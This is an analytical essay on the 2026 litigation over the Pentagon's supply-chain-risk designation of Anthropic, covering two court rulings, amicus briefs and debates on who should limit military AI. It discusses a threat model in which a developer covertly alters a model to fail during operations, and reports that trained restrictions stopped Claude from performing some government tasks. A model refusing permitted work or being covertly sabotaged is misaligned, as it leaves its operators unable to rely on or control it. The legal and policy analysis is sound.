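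## Whether a usage restriction can be a supply chain risk

When Anthropic refused to drop the two prohibitions, the Pentagon could have bought another company's model, and Anthropic offered to help with the switch. Hegseth went further and designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a formal finding that lets the government exclude a supplier from sensitive systems. He made two designations under separate statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge each in a different court. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California struck one down on August 27, 2026, and the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other on September 25.

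### Two statutes, two definitions

Both laws plainly cover a chip maker that hides a circuit in its products to copy secret data for a foreign government. The older law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, grew out of Congress's concern in 2010 that globalization of the technology industry had exposed the Pentagon's systems to attack. Pentagon instructions from 2012 described the danger as sabotage or subversion by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". The newer law, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 and gives agency heads across the government a similar power.

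The definitions share most of their wording, but the differences matter a great deal for a company like Anthropic.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
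| To what | A national security system, such as one for intelligence or military command | Covered information technology |
| At what stage | From design to maintenance | From design to retirement |
| With what effect | "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise degrade" its function | "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" its function or the information on it |
| Who makes the finding | The secretary of defense | The head of the agency |
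| Notice to the supplier | Not required beforehand by the statute | Required beforehand, unless the matter is urgent |
| Where the supplier can sue | A federal district court | Only the D.C. Circuit, within 60 days |

Anthropic certainly counts as "any person", since the law generally treats companies as persons. It is harder to call an American company an adversary, especially one that the Pentagon had granted a Top Secret facility clearance.

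The verbs differ too. "Subvert" and "degrade" in § 3252 both imply harm. "Manipulate" in § 4713 often does, but it can also mean simply to handle or adjust. A car maker that limits its cars to 120 miles an hour has manipulated their function in this sense, though few people would say it had subverted them. But "manipulate" comes at the end of a list of hostile acts, and courts often read a general term at the end of such a list as covering only similar acts. Read that way, § 4713 is much closer to § 3252, and a supplier that openly trains its model to refuse some requests probably falls outside both.

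Under either statute, the official must determine in writing that the exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. The exclusion applies to government purchases and can extend to subcontractors, but it does not stop a defense contractor from doing unrelated business with the supplier.

### What the government did from February 27 to March 6

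The government announced its decision before it had prepared the formal findings.

- February 27, 3:47 p.m.: Trump posted on Truth Social that every federal agency must immediately stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out.
- February 27, a little over an hour later: Hegseth posted on X that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He added that no company doing business with the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic".
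- February 27 to March 3: Civilian agencies began to comply. The General Services Administration suspended Claude on its AI platform, the Office of Personnel Management blocked access, and the Treasury announced that it was ending all use. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission turned down a request to use Claude.
- March 2: Michael completed a four-page memo explaining why Anthropic was a risk.
- March 3: Hegseth signed the designations under both statutes.
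- March 4: Anthropic received notice of them.
- March 5 or 6: The Pentagon's chief information officer ordered the department to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Lin dates the order to March 5, while Bot Mutiny, summarizing the D.C. Circuit's opinion, gives March 6.

Hegseth's order to contractors was by far the broadest of these measures. Read literally, it would have barred a company that made boots for the Army from using Claude even to answer email. It would also have required AWS to stop hosting Claude for its commercial customers, because Amazon does business with the military.

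More than a hundred corporate customers soon contacted Anthropic to express fear or confusion, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would reduce its defense-related revenue by 50 to 100 percent and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

### The Pentagon's argument

Michael's memo contains two arguments. One is that the usage restrictions were themselves the risk. By restricting the military more than the law does, he wrote, Anthropic was seeking "an operational veto", and this met the definition in § 3252. The other argument concerns what Anthropic might do to its model, and government lawyers relied on it more heavily in court. It runs roughly as follows:

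1. The developer of an AI model determines through training what the model will and won't do, and nobody else can fully inspect the result.
2. Anthropic objects to some lawful military uses. It refused to permit them, criticized the Pentagon in public, and questioned the use of Claude in an operation.
3. Anthropic might therefore alter Claude so that it fails or refuses during an operation the company disapproves of.
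4. Testing might not reveal the change, and a failure in combat could cost lives.
5. The Pentagon should therefore remove Claude from its systems, including those that contractors supply.

The claims about training are true, but they apply to every AI developer, as the government conceded in Lin's court. The argument therefore depends on the claim that Anthropic's objections make sabotage more likely.

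A company that planned to sabotage the military would do better to accept the Pentagon's terms and keep quiet than to argue about them for three months. The government's lawyers seem to have partly recognized this, since they told Lin that Anthropic could "surreptitiously alter" Claude whatever the contract allowed. But if signing the terms would not have removed the risk of sabotage, it is hard to see why refusing to sign them was such strong evidence of it.

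The argument is stronger without the accusation of sabotage. A developer that trains its model to follow ethical principles might, without meaning to, produce one that refuses a legitimate order. To a commander, that failure matters about as much whether or not the developer intended it. This version fits the word "manipulate" much better than "subvert", which helps to explain why the government lost under one statute and won under the other.

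Michael also wrote that a "potentially manageable" disagreement had grown into an unacceptable threat during the negotiations. His reasons included that Anthropic was using the talks for public relations and behaving "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". These reasons helped Anthropic in court, because the Constitution restricts the government's power to punish a company for what it tells the press.

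### Judge Lin's ruling on § 3252

Lin ruled that Anthropic did not meet the definition of a supply chain risk in § 3252. In her reading, the statute covers covert acts and hacks, and a supplier does not become an adversary by asking questions or "stubbornly" insisting on contract terms. She found no articulable reason to suspect that Anthropic would sabotage its own model. By then the government no longer relied on the claim that Anthropic could interfere with a deployed copy of Claude, which Anthropic had no means of doing.

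The Pentagon had also skipped several steps. Hegseth stated that less intrusive measures were unavailable, but nothing in the record showed that anyone had considered any. His notices to congressional committees lacked the required discussion of alternatives. Pentagon regulations call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael had written it while negotiating with the company. These findings would be a serious problem for the designation even if a higher court read "adversary" more broadly.

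Lin's most contested finding is that the government retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, in violation of the First Amendment. Anthropic's restrictions had been in place for two years without anyone at the Pentagon recording a concern about supply chain risk. The government made its threat only after the dispute reached the press, and it acted the day after Amodei publicly refused. In his post, Hegseth accused the company of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling". Lin concluded that the government wanted to make a public example of a critic.

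She also thought officials' behavior was inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage. Hegseth had threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which would have meant treating the company as essential. Michael's March 4 email about being "very close" to a deal came two days after his memo describing Anthropic as hostile.

The government replied that it would have made the same decision if Anthropic had refused the contract term without commenting publicly. This argument has some merit. In his February 24 ultimatum, Hegseth demanded that Anthropic accept all lawful uses, not that Amodei stop giving interviews, and a company that had signed would probably have escaped designation. The Pentagon had also changed its policy in the January memorandum, so its two years of tolerating the restrictions prove less than Lin suggested. But Anthropic's refusal of a contract term cannot explain why the Treasury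 had to stop using Claude, or why a boot maker could not use it. Retaliation explains those measures much better than it explains the Pentagon's decision to remove Claude from its own systems.

At the hearing, Lin asked the government's lawyer whether it would be unconstitutional to cancel a contract solely to stop public criticism of the president. The lawyer would not give a yes or no answer.

Lin also held that Anthropic should have had a chance to respond before the government acted. A short exchange could have corrected Michael's mistaken belief that Anthropic could switch Claude off. She relied partly on a D.C. Circuit decision from earlier in August, which required the Pentagon to give notice to Hesai, a company it had labeled a "Chinese military company".

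Lin set aside the § 3252 designation and blocked both the government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. The government had already conceded that no statute authorized the order to contractors. Lin rejected Anthropic's separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and found that some agencies had taken no final action against the company. She also stressed that the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

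The America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, objected to the ruling the next day. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026), a fellow at the institute, agreed with Lin that national security can't end judicial review. But he argued that she had given too little weight to the uncertainty an important supplier creates when it "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology". That uncertainty is a good reason for the Pentagon to change suppliers, but it doesn't show that the supplier is an adversary, which § 3252 requires.

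### The D.C. Circuit's ruling on § 4713

On April 8, the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the § 4713 designation while the case was pending. It weighed the "relatively contained" financial harm to one company against the prospect of judges managing how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war.

The same three judges heard arguments on May 19. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, both Trump appointees, thought the unpredictability of AI and the government's distrust of the company might be enough to justify the label. "This is a fundamental black box," Rao said. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson sharply criticized Hegseth's decision.

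The D.C. Circuit ruled for the Pentagon two to one, with Henderson dissenting. Katsas, writing for himself and Rao, held that shaping a model through training can count as "manipulating" it under § 4713, whatever the developer's motive. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion in three facts. Anthropic admits that it encodes restrictions into Claude. Those restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from performing tasks for government users. A dispute over whether Anthropic's contract allowed Claude to be used in an overseas operation had left the Pentagon unsure that the model would "perform as needed and intended".

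The two prohibitions were contract terms that no software enforced, so the evidence of encoded restrictions and past refusals, though real, has little to do with them. The Pentagon would have faced the same trained refusals if Anthropic had deleted both prohibitions. The majority's best answer would be that a company willing to train its values into a model might one day also train in its views on surveillance and weapons. That is possible, but no one has shown that Anthropic did so in the two years it had supplied the Pentagon.

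The dispute over the operation is weaker evidence, because Amodei had assured the Pentagon before any designation that Anthropic did not object. The Anthropic executive's question to Palantir may have been unwelcome, but it is hard to see how it made the software less reliable.

On free speech, the majority held that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not for supporting AI regulation. On notice, it held that the Pentagon informed the company promptly and then gave it a fair chance to object, which § 4713 permits when the matter is urgent. Anthropic (2026) disputed the fairness of the process in its brief, stating that it received the formal determination on March 19, sixteen days after Hegseth signed it and ten days after the company sued.

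Katsas described the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down unexpectedly and causing military operations to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). This fear is reasonable, and judges are poorly placed to tell a defense secretary how much of this risk to accept. But under the statute, it also matters whether a less intrusive measure would have worked. The Pentagon could have kept testing Claude before each deployment while it moved to another supplier, and in practice it did much the same, because it went on using Claude for months.

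Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, pointed out that the Pentagon had invoked a rarely used statute instead of winding down its relationship with Anthropic through ordinary procurement. The government answered that ordinary procurement would not address Anthropic's role as a subcontractor. This argument has some merit, since Claude mostly reached the Pentagon through companies such as Palantir. But Lin noted that Michael had never mentioned the problem in his memo, and that rules already restrict subcontracts with suppliers the government has barred.

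The majority's reading of "manipulate" has also drawn criticism. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) objected that the court relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, when Congress's own words point to a different kind of threat. The majority's reading is indeed too broad. Every developer trains its model to do some things and avoid others, and so manipulates the model's function in the neutral sense of the word. Almost any AI supplier would then meet the definition, and the only remaining protections would be the requirements that exclusion be necessary and that no milder measure be available, which the majority did not enforce very strictly.

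### Why both rulings can stand

| Question | Judge Lin, August 27 | D.C. Circuit majority, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| What did the court review? | The § 3252 designation, Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors | The § 4713 designation |
| Does a restriction count as a supply chain risk? | No, because the law is aimed at an adversary's covert acts | It can, because training a model to refuse tasks may "manipulate" it |
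| Does the motive matter? | Yes | No |
| Was there evidence of a risk? | No articulable basis to suspect sabotage, and no access to deployed models | Ample support, from built-in restrictions and past refusals |
| Did the government punish speech? | Yes | No, it acted on a refused contract term |
| Was the notice adequate? | No, it should have come first | Yes |

The rulings concern different government actions under different laws. A company can be "any person" without being an adversary, and it can manipulate a product without subverting it. Congress also gave the D.C. Circuit alone the power to hear challenges under § 4713, so Lin could not review that designation. The D.C. Circuit's decision does not bind her either, because appeals from her court go to the Ninth Circuit.

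The constitutional findings are harder to reconcile because Hegseth signed both designations on the same day and for the same reasons. He acted mainly because of either a contract term or criticism. A higher court could still accept part of each ruling by holding that the Pentagon excluded Claude from its own systems because of the contract, and that the government imposed the wider bans as punishment.

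For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and out of contractors' work for it, but it cannot order contractors to cut their other ties with Anthropic. Civilian agencies are free to buy Claude.

Neither ruling is necessarily final. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and by mid-November the court had not announced whether it would. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, but the disagreement with Lin and the novelty of the subject also make a rehearing more likely than usual.

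In California, the government appealed Lin's earlier, preliminary order to the Ninth Circuit on April 2. Both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. A final judgment normally replaces a preliminary order, so the government would probably need a new appeal to overturn Lin's August decision.

### Removing Claude while asking for Mythos

Two orders set different deadlines for removing Claude. Hegseth's six months ended on August 27, by coincidence the day of Lin's ruling, and the chief information officer's 180 days ended in early September. Lin had blocked the § 3252 designation in March, but she expressly allowed the Pentagon to switch to other suppliers by lawful means. The § 4713 designation remained in force throughout.

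The Pentagon missed both dates. Some classified work had still not moved in September. In October, the Pentagon said it had stopped using Claude.

It is unclear exactly when Claude left Maven. The military was still using it against Iran in mid-March. In September, Michael said that Palantir's work had moved months before, which could mean any time between spring and midsummer. The date matters because the Pentagon was arguing in court that Claude might fail during an operation, and the longer Claude stayed in Maven, the harder it is to believe that officials considered this an urgent danger.

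In its request to suspend the designation, Anthropic similarly pointed out that the Pentagon had ordered it to keep providing Claude for up to six months while forbidding other contractors to use it. Despite the apparent inconsistency, the phase-out doesn't prove that the fear was false, because removing Claude overnight, at the start of a war, might have been more dangerous than keeping it. But the delay weakens the claim that there was no time to hear from Anthropic first.

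The government's interest in Mythos is harder to explain. On April 7, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, a program to use its new Mythos model for defensive cybersecurity. It had already briefed senior officials at several agencies. On April 17, Amodei met White House officials to discuss working together, and Anthropic described the talks as "productive and constructive." Lin cited news reports from around that time that the Office of Management and Budget was preparing rules for agencies to use Mythos, and that NASA and the NSA had begun deploying it.

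The NSA is part of the Pentagon, so if the reports are right, somebody must have made an exception to the removal order or ignored it. If the worry is an overcautious model, a defender of the Pentagon could argue that looking for flaws in software is less risky than fighting a war, because a refusal from Mythos would only waste an engineer's time. That argument doesn't address sabotage, since a hostile supplier could do enormous damage with a model that examines the government's software for weaknesses. Lin noted that the government had submitted no evidence explaining the contradiction.

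### What another supplier risks by keeping a restriction

If OpenAI refused a Pentagon request to delete the ban on domestic surveillance when its agreement came up for renewal, the Pentagon could probably designate it a supply chain risk under § 4713. OpenAI trains its models to refuse some requests, and it would have rejected a term the Pentagon considers essential. It also says it runs its own safety software on the Pentagon's networks, which would give it far more ability to interrupt an operation than Anthropic had. OpenAI is safe for now because the Pentagon accepted its restrictions, but the D.C. Circuit's reasoning would give it little protection if the Pentagon changed its mind.

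A supplier whose restrictions appear only in its contract might have a better defense, because the majority relied on the restrictions that Anthropic had built into Claude. If a mapping company's license prohibits using its maps to track protesters, but its software works the same for everyone, the company has not obviously manipulated anything. But the majority also counted a disagreement over contract terms as a reason to doubt the model, so the mapping company could not be sure that this defense would succeed.

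CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) called attention to this uncertainty. CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, had supported Anthropic in the case, but its concern is fair. A contractor can much more easily comply with a rule against dealing with foreign saboteurs than predict which of its American suppliers will have a contract dispute with the Pentagon.

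Public criticism adds less legal risk than it might seem to. Under Lin's ruling, the government may not punish a supplier for arguing its case in the press, and even the D.C. Circuit majority did not claim that it could. But the two courts disagreed about whether the same events amounted to punishment, and Michael's memo treated Anthropic's press statements as evidence of danger, so a cautious company might prefer to say nothing.

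The harm to a designated company may be smaller than Anthropic feared. Government lawyers cited reports that Anthropic's revenue grew strongly between April and June. Lin gave the reports little weight because her injunction had by then blocked most of the measures. But the § 4713 designation was in force during those months, so the growth suggests that a large company with many commercial customers can survive exclusion from the Pentagon's systems, though a small firm that sells mainly to defense contractors might not.

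*What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, a Law360 article by lawyers at Blank Rome, advised contractors to consider, among other steps, whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. Section 4713 does not require that, because it applies to a contractor's work for the agency and not to its payroll or marketing. But separating the two is expensive, and a company that depends on the Pentagon may decide to drop Claude altogether. If enough contractors do, Anthropic could lose much of the business that Lin's ruling was meant to protect.

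## Who should set the limits

The courts ruled only on what the government may do to a supplier that insists on a restriction. Retired officers, trade associations, civil-liberties groups, theologians and the developers' own staff addressed the wider question of who should limit military uses of AI. Many of them filed friend-of-the-court briefs, in which outsiders advise the judges. The D.C. Circuit docket lists fifteen such briefs supporting Anthropic in the main round of April 2026, and one supporting the government.

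The count overstates support for letting companies set the limits. Several of Anthropic's supporters objected to the supply chain risk designation but accepted that the Pentagon could refuse to buy Claude.

### Elected officials

The lone brief for the government came from the America First Policy Institute (AFPI). O’Neill (2026), in *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case*, summed up its position by saying that operational control "can't rest with a private permission structure". Combined with the Pentagon's own statements, the argument runs roughly as follows:

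1. Officials who answer to voters should decide how the country fights.
2. A supplier that forbids some lawful operations makes part of that decision itself.
3. Forces need tools that behave predictably, and a supplier's conditions make them less predictable.
4. The law already limits the military, so the public loses little if company restrictions disappear.

Almost nobody in the dispute rejects the first premise. Amodei himself wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was "bad for society" when companies abandon democratic norms because they dislike who is in power, which Fortune (2026) took as a veiled reply to Amodei. Most of what happens on classified networks is secret, and voters cannot judge uses of AI they never hear about. But this secrecy is a better argument for oversight by Congress than by a supplier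 like Anthropic, which nobody elected and which can't see those uses either.

The second premise is more doubtful. If Anthropic won't supply Claude for mass surveillance, the Pentagon can still decide to conduct it with something else. AFPI partly accepts this. Thayer wrote that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but may not become embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". The two sides therefore agree that a supplier may refuse to sell to the Pentagon at all, but disagree about whether it may sell for some uses and not others.

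AFPI treats partial refusal differently because officers come to rely on a model, and losing it in the middle of an operation is much worse than never having had it. This is a fair point, but it doesn't fit Anthropic's case well, because the company's restrictions were in its terms from the start. The Pentagon built Claude into its systems anyway and only later changed its own policy.

On predictability, AFPI argues that a supplier's power to withhold, alter or condition access creates a risk even if the supplier intends no sabotage. But deleting a contract term doesn't make a language model more reliable. A model that mistakes buses for tanks will do so under any contract, and it will keep its trained refusals. A written ban that everyone has read is among the more predictable parts of using such a model. Bans can be unclear when they rely on words like "mass", but clearer wording would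 solve much of that problem.

The fourth premise is the weakest. Agencies can buy Americans' location records without a warrant, and the main rules on autonomous weapons are in a directive that the Pentagon can rewrite. A defender of the Pentagon can answer that elected legislators, not companies, should fill such gaps. That may well be right, but it doesn't show that existing law is enough.

### Suppliers

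Companies often limit what customers may do with their products. In 2016 Pfizer barred its distributors from reselling several of its drugs for use in executions, which were legal in many states. The states kept the power to execute people but had to find other drugs or methods. On this view, Anthropic may likewise decide which uses Claude is fit for, and the Pentagon may buy from another company.

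Former national security officials argued in a brief, excerpted by the Society for the Rule of Law, that a private company may decide how to set up what it sells for lawful purposes, and that the Pentagon is equally free not to buy it. A group of 149 former judges, appointed by presidents of both parties, added that "no one is trying to force the Department to contract with Anthropic", according to a CNN report carried by KVIA. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance Foundation (2026), which campaigns for free markets, agreed that the government may decline to do business with a company that can't meet its terms, but objected that the government had also blacklisted Anthropic everywhere else.

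Retired military leaders, including former CIA director Michael Hayden and former Coast Guard head Thad Allen, also sided with Anthropic. They argued that Hegseth's conduct threatened the rule-of-law principles that have strengthened the military, Newsday reported. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank often sympathetic to the administration's technology policy, wrote that the Pentagon's power over supply chains "deserves serious respect", but that Congress had set conditions on using it.

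Only one of Anthropic's two prohibitions is about what Claude is "fit for". Anthropic says that Claude is too unreliable for autonomous warfare, much as an engine maker might say that its engine will fail above a certain altitude. It objects to mass surveillance because Claude would be good at it. This is a moral objection, and the comparison with engines doesn't support it.

But a supplier is free to refuse without a technical reason. Pfizer barred the use of its drugs in lethal injections even though the drugs worked. A group of Catholic theologians and ethicists defended Anthropic on moral grounds, arguing that mass surveillance treats people as objects and sources of data. Zeale reported that they did not necessarily support Anthropic or the goals of AI development, but wanted to back the company's "principled ethical stance on AI use".

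FIRE and EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression* (2026), which the libertarian Cato Institute joined, went further, arguing that people at Anthropic express their values through Claude's design and usage policy, so the demand to remove the restrictions was a demand that the company change its speech. The argument is more persuasive for Claude's training, which shapes what the model writes, than for a contract term that restricts what a customer does with the output. If a model's design is protected speech, a law requiring safer designs also becomes harder to defend, which some of the argument's supporters would dislike. Congress could still limit what the Pentagon does with a model.

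The other half of this position is that the customer can buy elsewhere. That was barely true in early 2026, when Claude was the only frontier model in wide use on classified networks, but by September the Pentagon had moved most of its work on those networks to other suppliers.

A supplier that refuses to assist with surveillance avoids taking part in it, but doesn't protect the people under surveillance if the Pentagon can replace that supplier. The Internet Governance Project, an academic research group, observed that a competitor willing to accommodate the government can immediately undercut a company that sets limits. The group wants the law to reward companies that keep meaningful safety standards and to protect them from retaliation.

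Some of the developers' employees tried to prevent this undercutting. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle* describes a letter in which Google and OpenAI staff urged their executives to "stand together" and keep refusing the Pentagon's demands. More than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind then filed a brief supporting Anthropic, calling the designation "an improper and arbitrary use of power" (Business Today's *OpenAI and Google employees defend Anthropic in lawsuit against U.S government* (2026)). But OpenAI signed within hours of Anthropic's deadline, and Google followed in April.

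Trade associations made a practical argument for respecting suppliers' terms. TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026) warned that technology companies would "rationally recalculate" whether government work was worth the risk if a dispute over contract terms could end in a designation. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (Bowne, 2023) gives the warning some support. Bowne surveyed and interviewed decision-makers at AI firms, who preferred flexible, negotiated contracts to fixed requirements. But the firms found the Pentagon an attractive customer despite its contracting rules.

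So far, the largest companies have not left. Microsoft filed a brief supporting Anthropic in March and signed its own agreement for "lawful operational use" in May. Any companies the designation scared away would probably be smaller, and their decisions not to bid would rarely make the news.

### Models that the military can replace

Since dependence is AFPI's main objection to partial refusal, one solution is to make the military less dependent. Wei and Shu propose this in their paper on "decision sovereignty", the state's control over how an AI system contributes to military decisions. They worry that, besides refusing outright, a supplier can change a model's behavior in an update or use the threat of withdrawal in negotiations. Over time, officers may also get used to asking only for what the dominant model will do.

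Wei and Shu propose treating models as interchangeable parts. Each model's output would go into a common format, so that the rest of the system doesn't depend on one developer's quirks. State-owned software would choose the model, apply the rules, keep the records and require human approval before anyone acts. The military would also prepare for the sudden loss of a model. Wei and Shu suggest testing any purchase by asking whether the mission could continue if one supplier changed its policy or withdrew.

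US policy is moving toward more competition among AI vendors. NSPM-11, the president's June memorandum, gave defense and intelligence agencies 120 days to revise their procurement so they could quickly adopt advanced models from multiple vendors, according to Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*. WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025) describes an earlier law requiring the intelligence agencies' chief information officer to draft optional model contract terms that reduce dependence on proprietary information and encourage competition.

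Interchangeable models weaken suppliers' limits because the customer can use whichever model has the fewest restrictions. Suppose the Pentagon's software can send a request to any of three models. Anthropic's contract forbids searching protesters' phone records, a second supplier's contract describes such searches as "not intended", and a third supplier has accepted all lawful uses. The software sends the search to the third model.

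But the same design removes the Pentagon's best reason for rejecting restrictions. If the Pentagon could switch models in minutes, a restriction on one of them would do little to block its plans. It could use Claude to translate intercepted messages, use other software for missile defense, and let Anthropic keep both prohibitions. Suppliers could more easily keep their restrictions, but the restrictions would protect the public less.

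A state-owned system could have its own strict limits. Wei and Shu would not allow a model's output to trigger an attack directly, a rule that closely resembles Anthropic's ban on lethal autonomous warfare. But in their design, the military owns the rule and can delete it.

Replaceability would weaken a developer's safeguards more if the military could also retrain the models. Trope (2026) argues in *When Deft Hands Are Needed* that the Pentagon needs intellectual property rights that let it modify AI systems with or without their makers' participation. These rights would help if a developer went bankrupt or stopped supporting an old model, but they would also let the Pentagon train away Claude's refusals.

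Changing the model does not reduce the military's dependence on the integrator. Palantir owns Maven and licenses it to the Army, Tech Policy Press noted in an article about fears that contractors could shut off or restrict military systems. The Pentagon replaced Claude inside Maven within months, but replacing Maven itself would be much harder.

US allies have even less control. Rosen notes that Claude reaches the UK Ministry of Defence mainly through Palantir. He also notes that the US designation could raise questions about whether allies may keep using Claude in joint programs and who would pay to remove it. A US government decision could take the model away from British officials, even though they answer to British voters. Wei and Shu's proposal might help, because allies could agree on common rules for records and human approval without all using the same model.

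### Critics of both sides

Some critics think developers should not work for the military at all. Bloomberg Government quotes a staff letter saying the leaders of Google, Microsoft and Amazon "must reject the Pentagon's advances". The Google employees who opposed all classified work gave the clearest reason, that a developer can't prevent harmful uses it can't see.

Anthropic's experience weakens the usual objection to refusing all military work, which is that the military would then rely on developers with fewer scruples. The company stayed and negotiated, but still lost most of the work within months. However, refusing everything would include refusing tasks such as translation or early warning of an attack. A developer that thinks these tasks save lives has a good reason to accept some military work, even if it has little influence over the rest.

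Other critics focus more on what developers' restrictions leave out than on whether developers take part. Five human rights and technology groups, including the Center for Constitutional Rights and Access Now, filed a brief in Lin's court supporting neither party. An earlier version, from four groups, argued that Anthropic's red line overlooks the danger to civilians from AI that is not fully autonomous (Abolitionist Law Center's *Human Rights & Tech Justice Organizations Urge Court to Take into Account* (2026)). The company could look principled by defending a ban on weapons that fire without human approval, while Claude helped people choose targets in Iran.

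Tech Justice Law Project's *Brief of Amici Curiae Human Rights and Technology Justice Organizations* (2026) argues that human approval of AI recommendations is not a real safeguard. Before an attack, the laws of war require officers to check that the target is military and that the expected harm to civilians is not excessive. AI bases its recommendations on far more data than a person can review in the time available, and officers who stopped to check the data properly would lose most of the speed they had gained. The groups conclude that the military can have that speed only by neglecting its legal duties.

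The conclusion is too strong. Much of the time before an attack goes into collecting images, translating messages and matching aircraft to targets. If Claude saved six hours of this work and officers spent one of them on a more careful check, the attack would be faster and more lawful. The groups reasonably reply that the Pentagon shows little interest in spending the time this way. They cite its slogan "speed wins" and Hegseth's description of rules of engagement as "stupid".

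Their evidence on human review is mixed. They cite a study in which 39 of 40 participants followed faulty automated recommendations that they could have checked, a striking result from a small sample. They also suggest that the high number of civilian deaths in Iran may reflect Claude's errors. The deaths could have many other causes, and nobody outside the military knows how much of the targeting Claude did.

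Even so, the groups are right that Anthropic's ban has a gap. They asked Lin to make clear that the Pentagon may not use even partly autonomous AI to kill without giving people adequate time to judge whether the targets are lawful. A developer could put a similar rule in its contract, and it would apply to many more attacks than a ban on fully autonomous weapons.

### Congress

Rosen argues that companies and the Pentagon should not settle these questions by contract. She says contracts cannot replace rules made for AI-enabled warfare, and points out that OpenAI negotiated its safeguards quickly, behind closed doors and without congressional oversight. The Center for American Progress's *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* reaches a similar conclusion from the political left and calls on Congress to put strong limits into the annual defense bill.

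A statute has several advantages over a usage restriction. It applies whichever model the Pentagon uses, so switching suppliers doesn't weaken it. The public can read it, and neither the Pentagon nor a developer can change it alone. Congress is also elected, which answers AFPI's complaint about companies.

Someone would still have to discover violations on classified networks, and the executive branch's lawyers would interpret the statute first, just as they interpret "lawful" now. But Congress, unlike Anthropic, can question officials under oath, examine classified programs and withhold money.

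Congress may also be unable to keep up with AI. A detailed law on testing language models might be out of date before it took effect. The two prohibitions are simpler. A law requiring a warrant before an agency buys location records, or human approval before a weapon attacks a person, would not depend much on which model was newest.

It is harder to say whether Congress will pass such a law. Congress would act mainly through its annual defense policy law, the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). The AI provisions in the NDAAs for fiscal years 2024 to 2026 mostly require the Pentagon to conduct studies and report on them, as this selection from Basumallik and colleagues' account shows.

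| Fiscal year | What the Pentagon must do | When |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Brief Congress on any change to its directive on autonomous weapons | Within 30 days of the change |
| 2025 | Report on its approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons | Every year through 2029 |
| 2026 | Notify Congress when it waives the directive, with reasons | Within 30 days of the waiver |
| 2026 | Create a standard way to assess its AI models, including their compliance with ethical principles | By June 2027, with major systems assessed by January 2028 |
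| 2026 | Report on advanced AI, including guardrails to keep people making the decisions | By January 31, 2027 |

None of these laws contains either of Anthropic's prohibitions. Still, the Pentagon must send Congress an unclassified explanation whenever it waives its own review of an autonomous weapon. This notice is useful because lawmakers can then object, though perhaps only after the weapon is in use.

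A bigger gap is that the assessments are required only for "major" systems. Basumallik and colleagues point out that such a system must have at least 500 users a year in the department. A very capable model used by a targeting cell of 40 officers might therefore not need an assessment, while a chatbot that helps thousands of people write memos would. The deadlines are also long for a technology whose leading models change several times a year.

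The bill for fiscal 2027 could go further. The House Armed Services Committee approved its version on June 4 (Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026)). An early text from one of the committee's subcommittees had sections on deploying AI models rapidly and on updating the policy for autonomous and AI-enabled systems. An update could make that policy stricter or looser.

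Representative Valerie Foushee proposed an amendment that came closer to the subject of the dispute. The text, which the House Rules Committee (2026) published in June, lists risks from advanced AI but does not prohibit them. They include domestic surveillance that implicates the Fourth Amendment, and systems that select, recommend or engage targets without meaningful human control. The word "recommend" covers software that suggests targets to an officer, which Anthropic's ban allows.

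The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its own rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). According to PolicyRisk's unofficial summary of what appears to be the same bill, the Pentagon would need rules on testing and human oversight before it could prototype, formally develop or field AI in weapons. That would put into law some of what the directive now requires only as policy.

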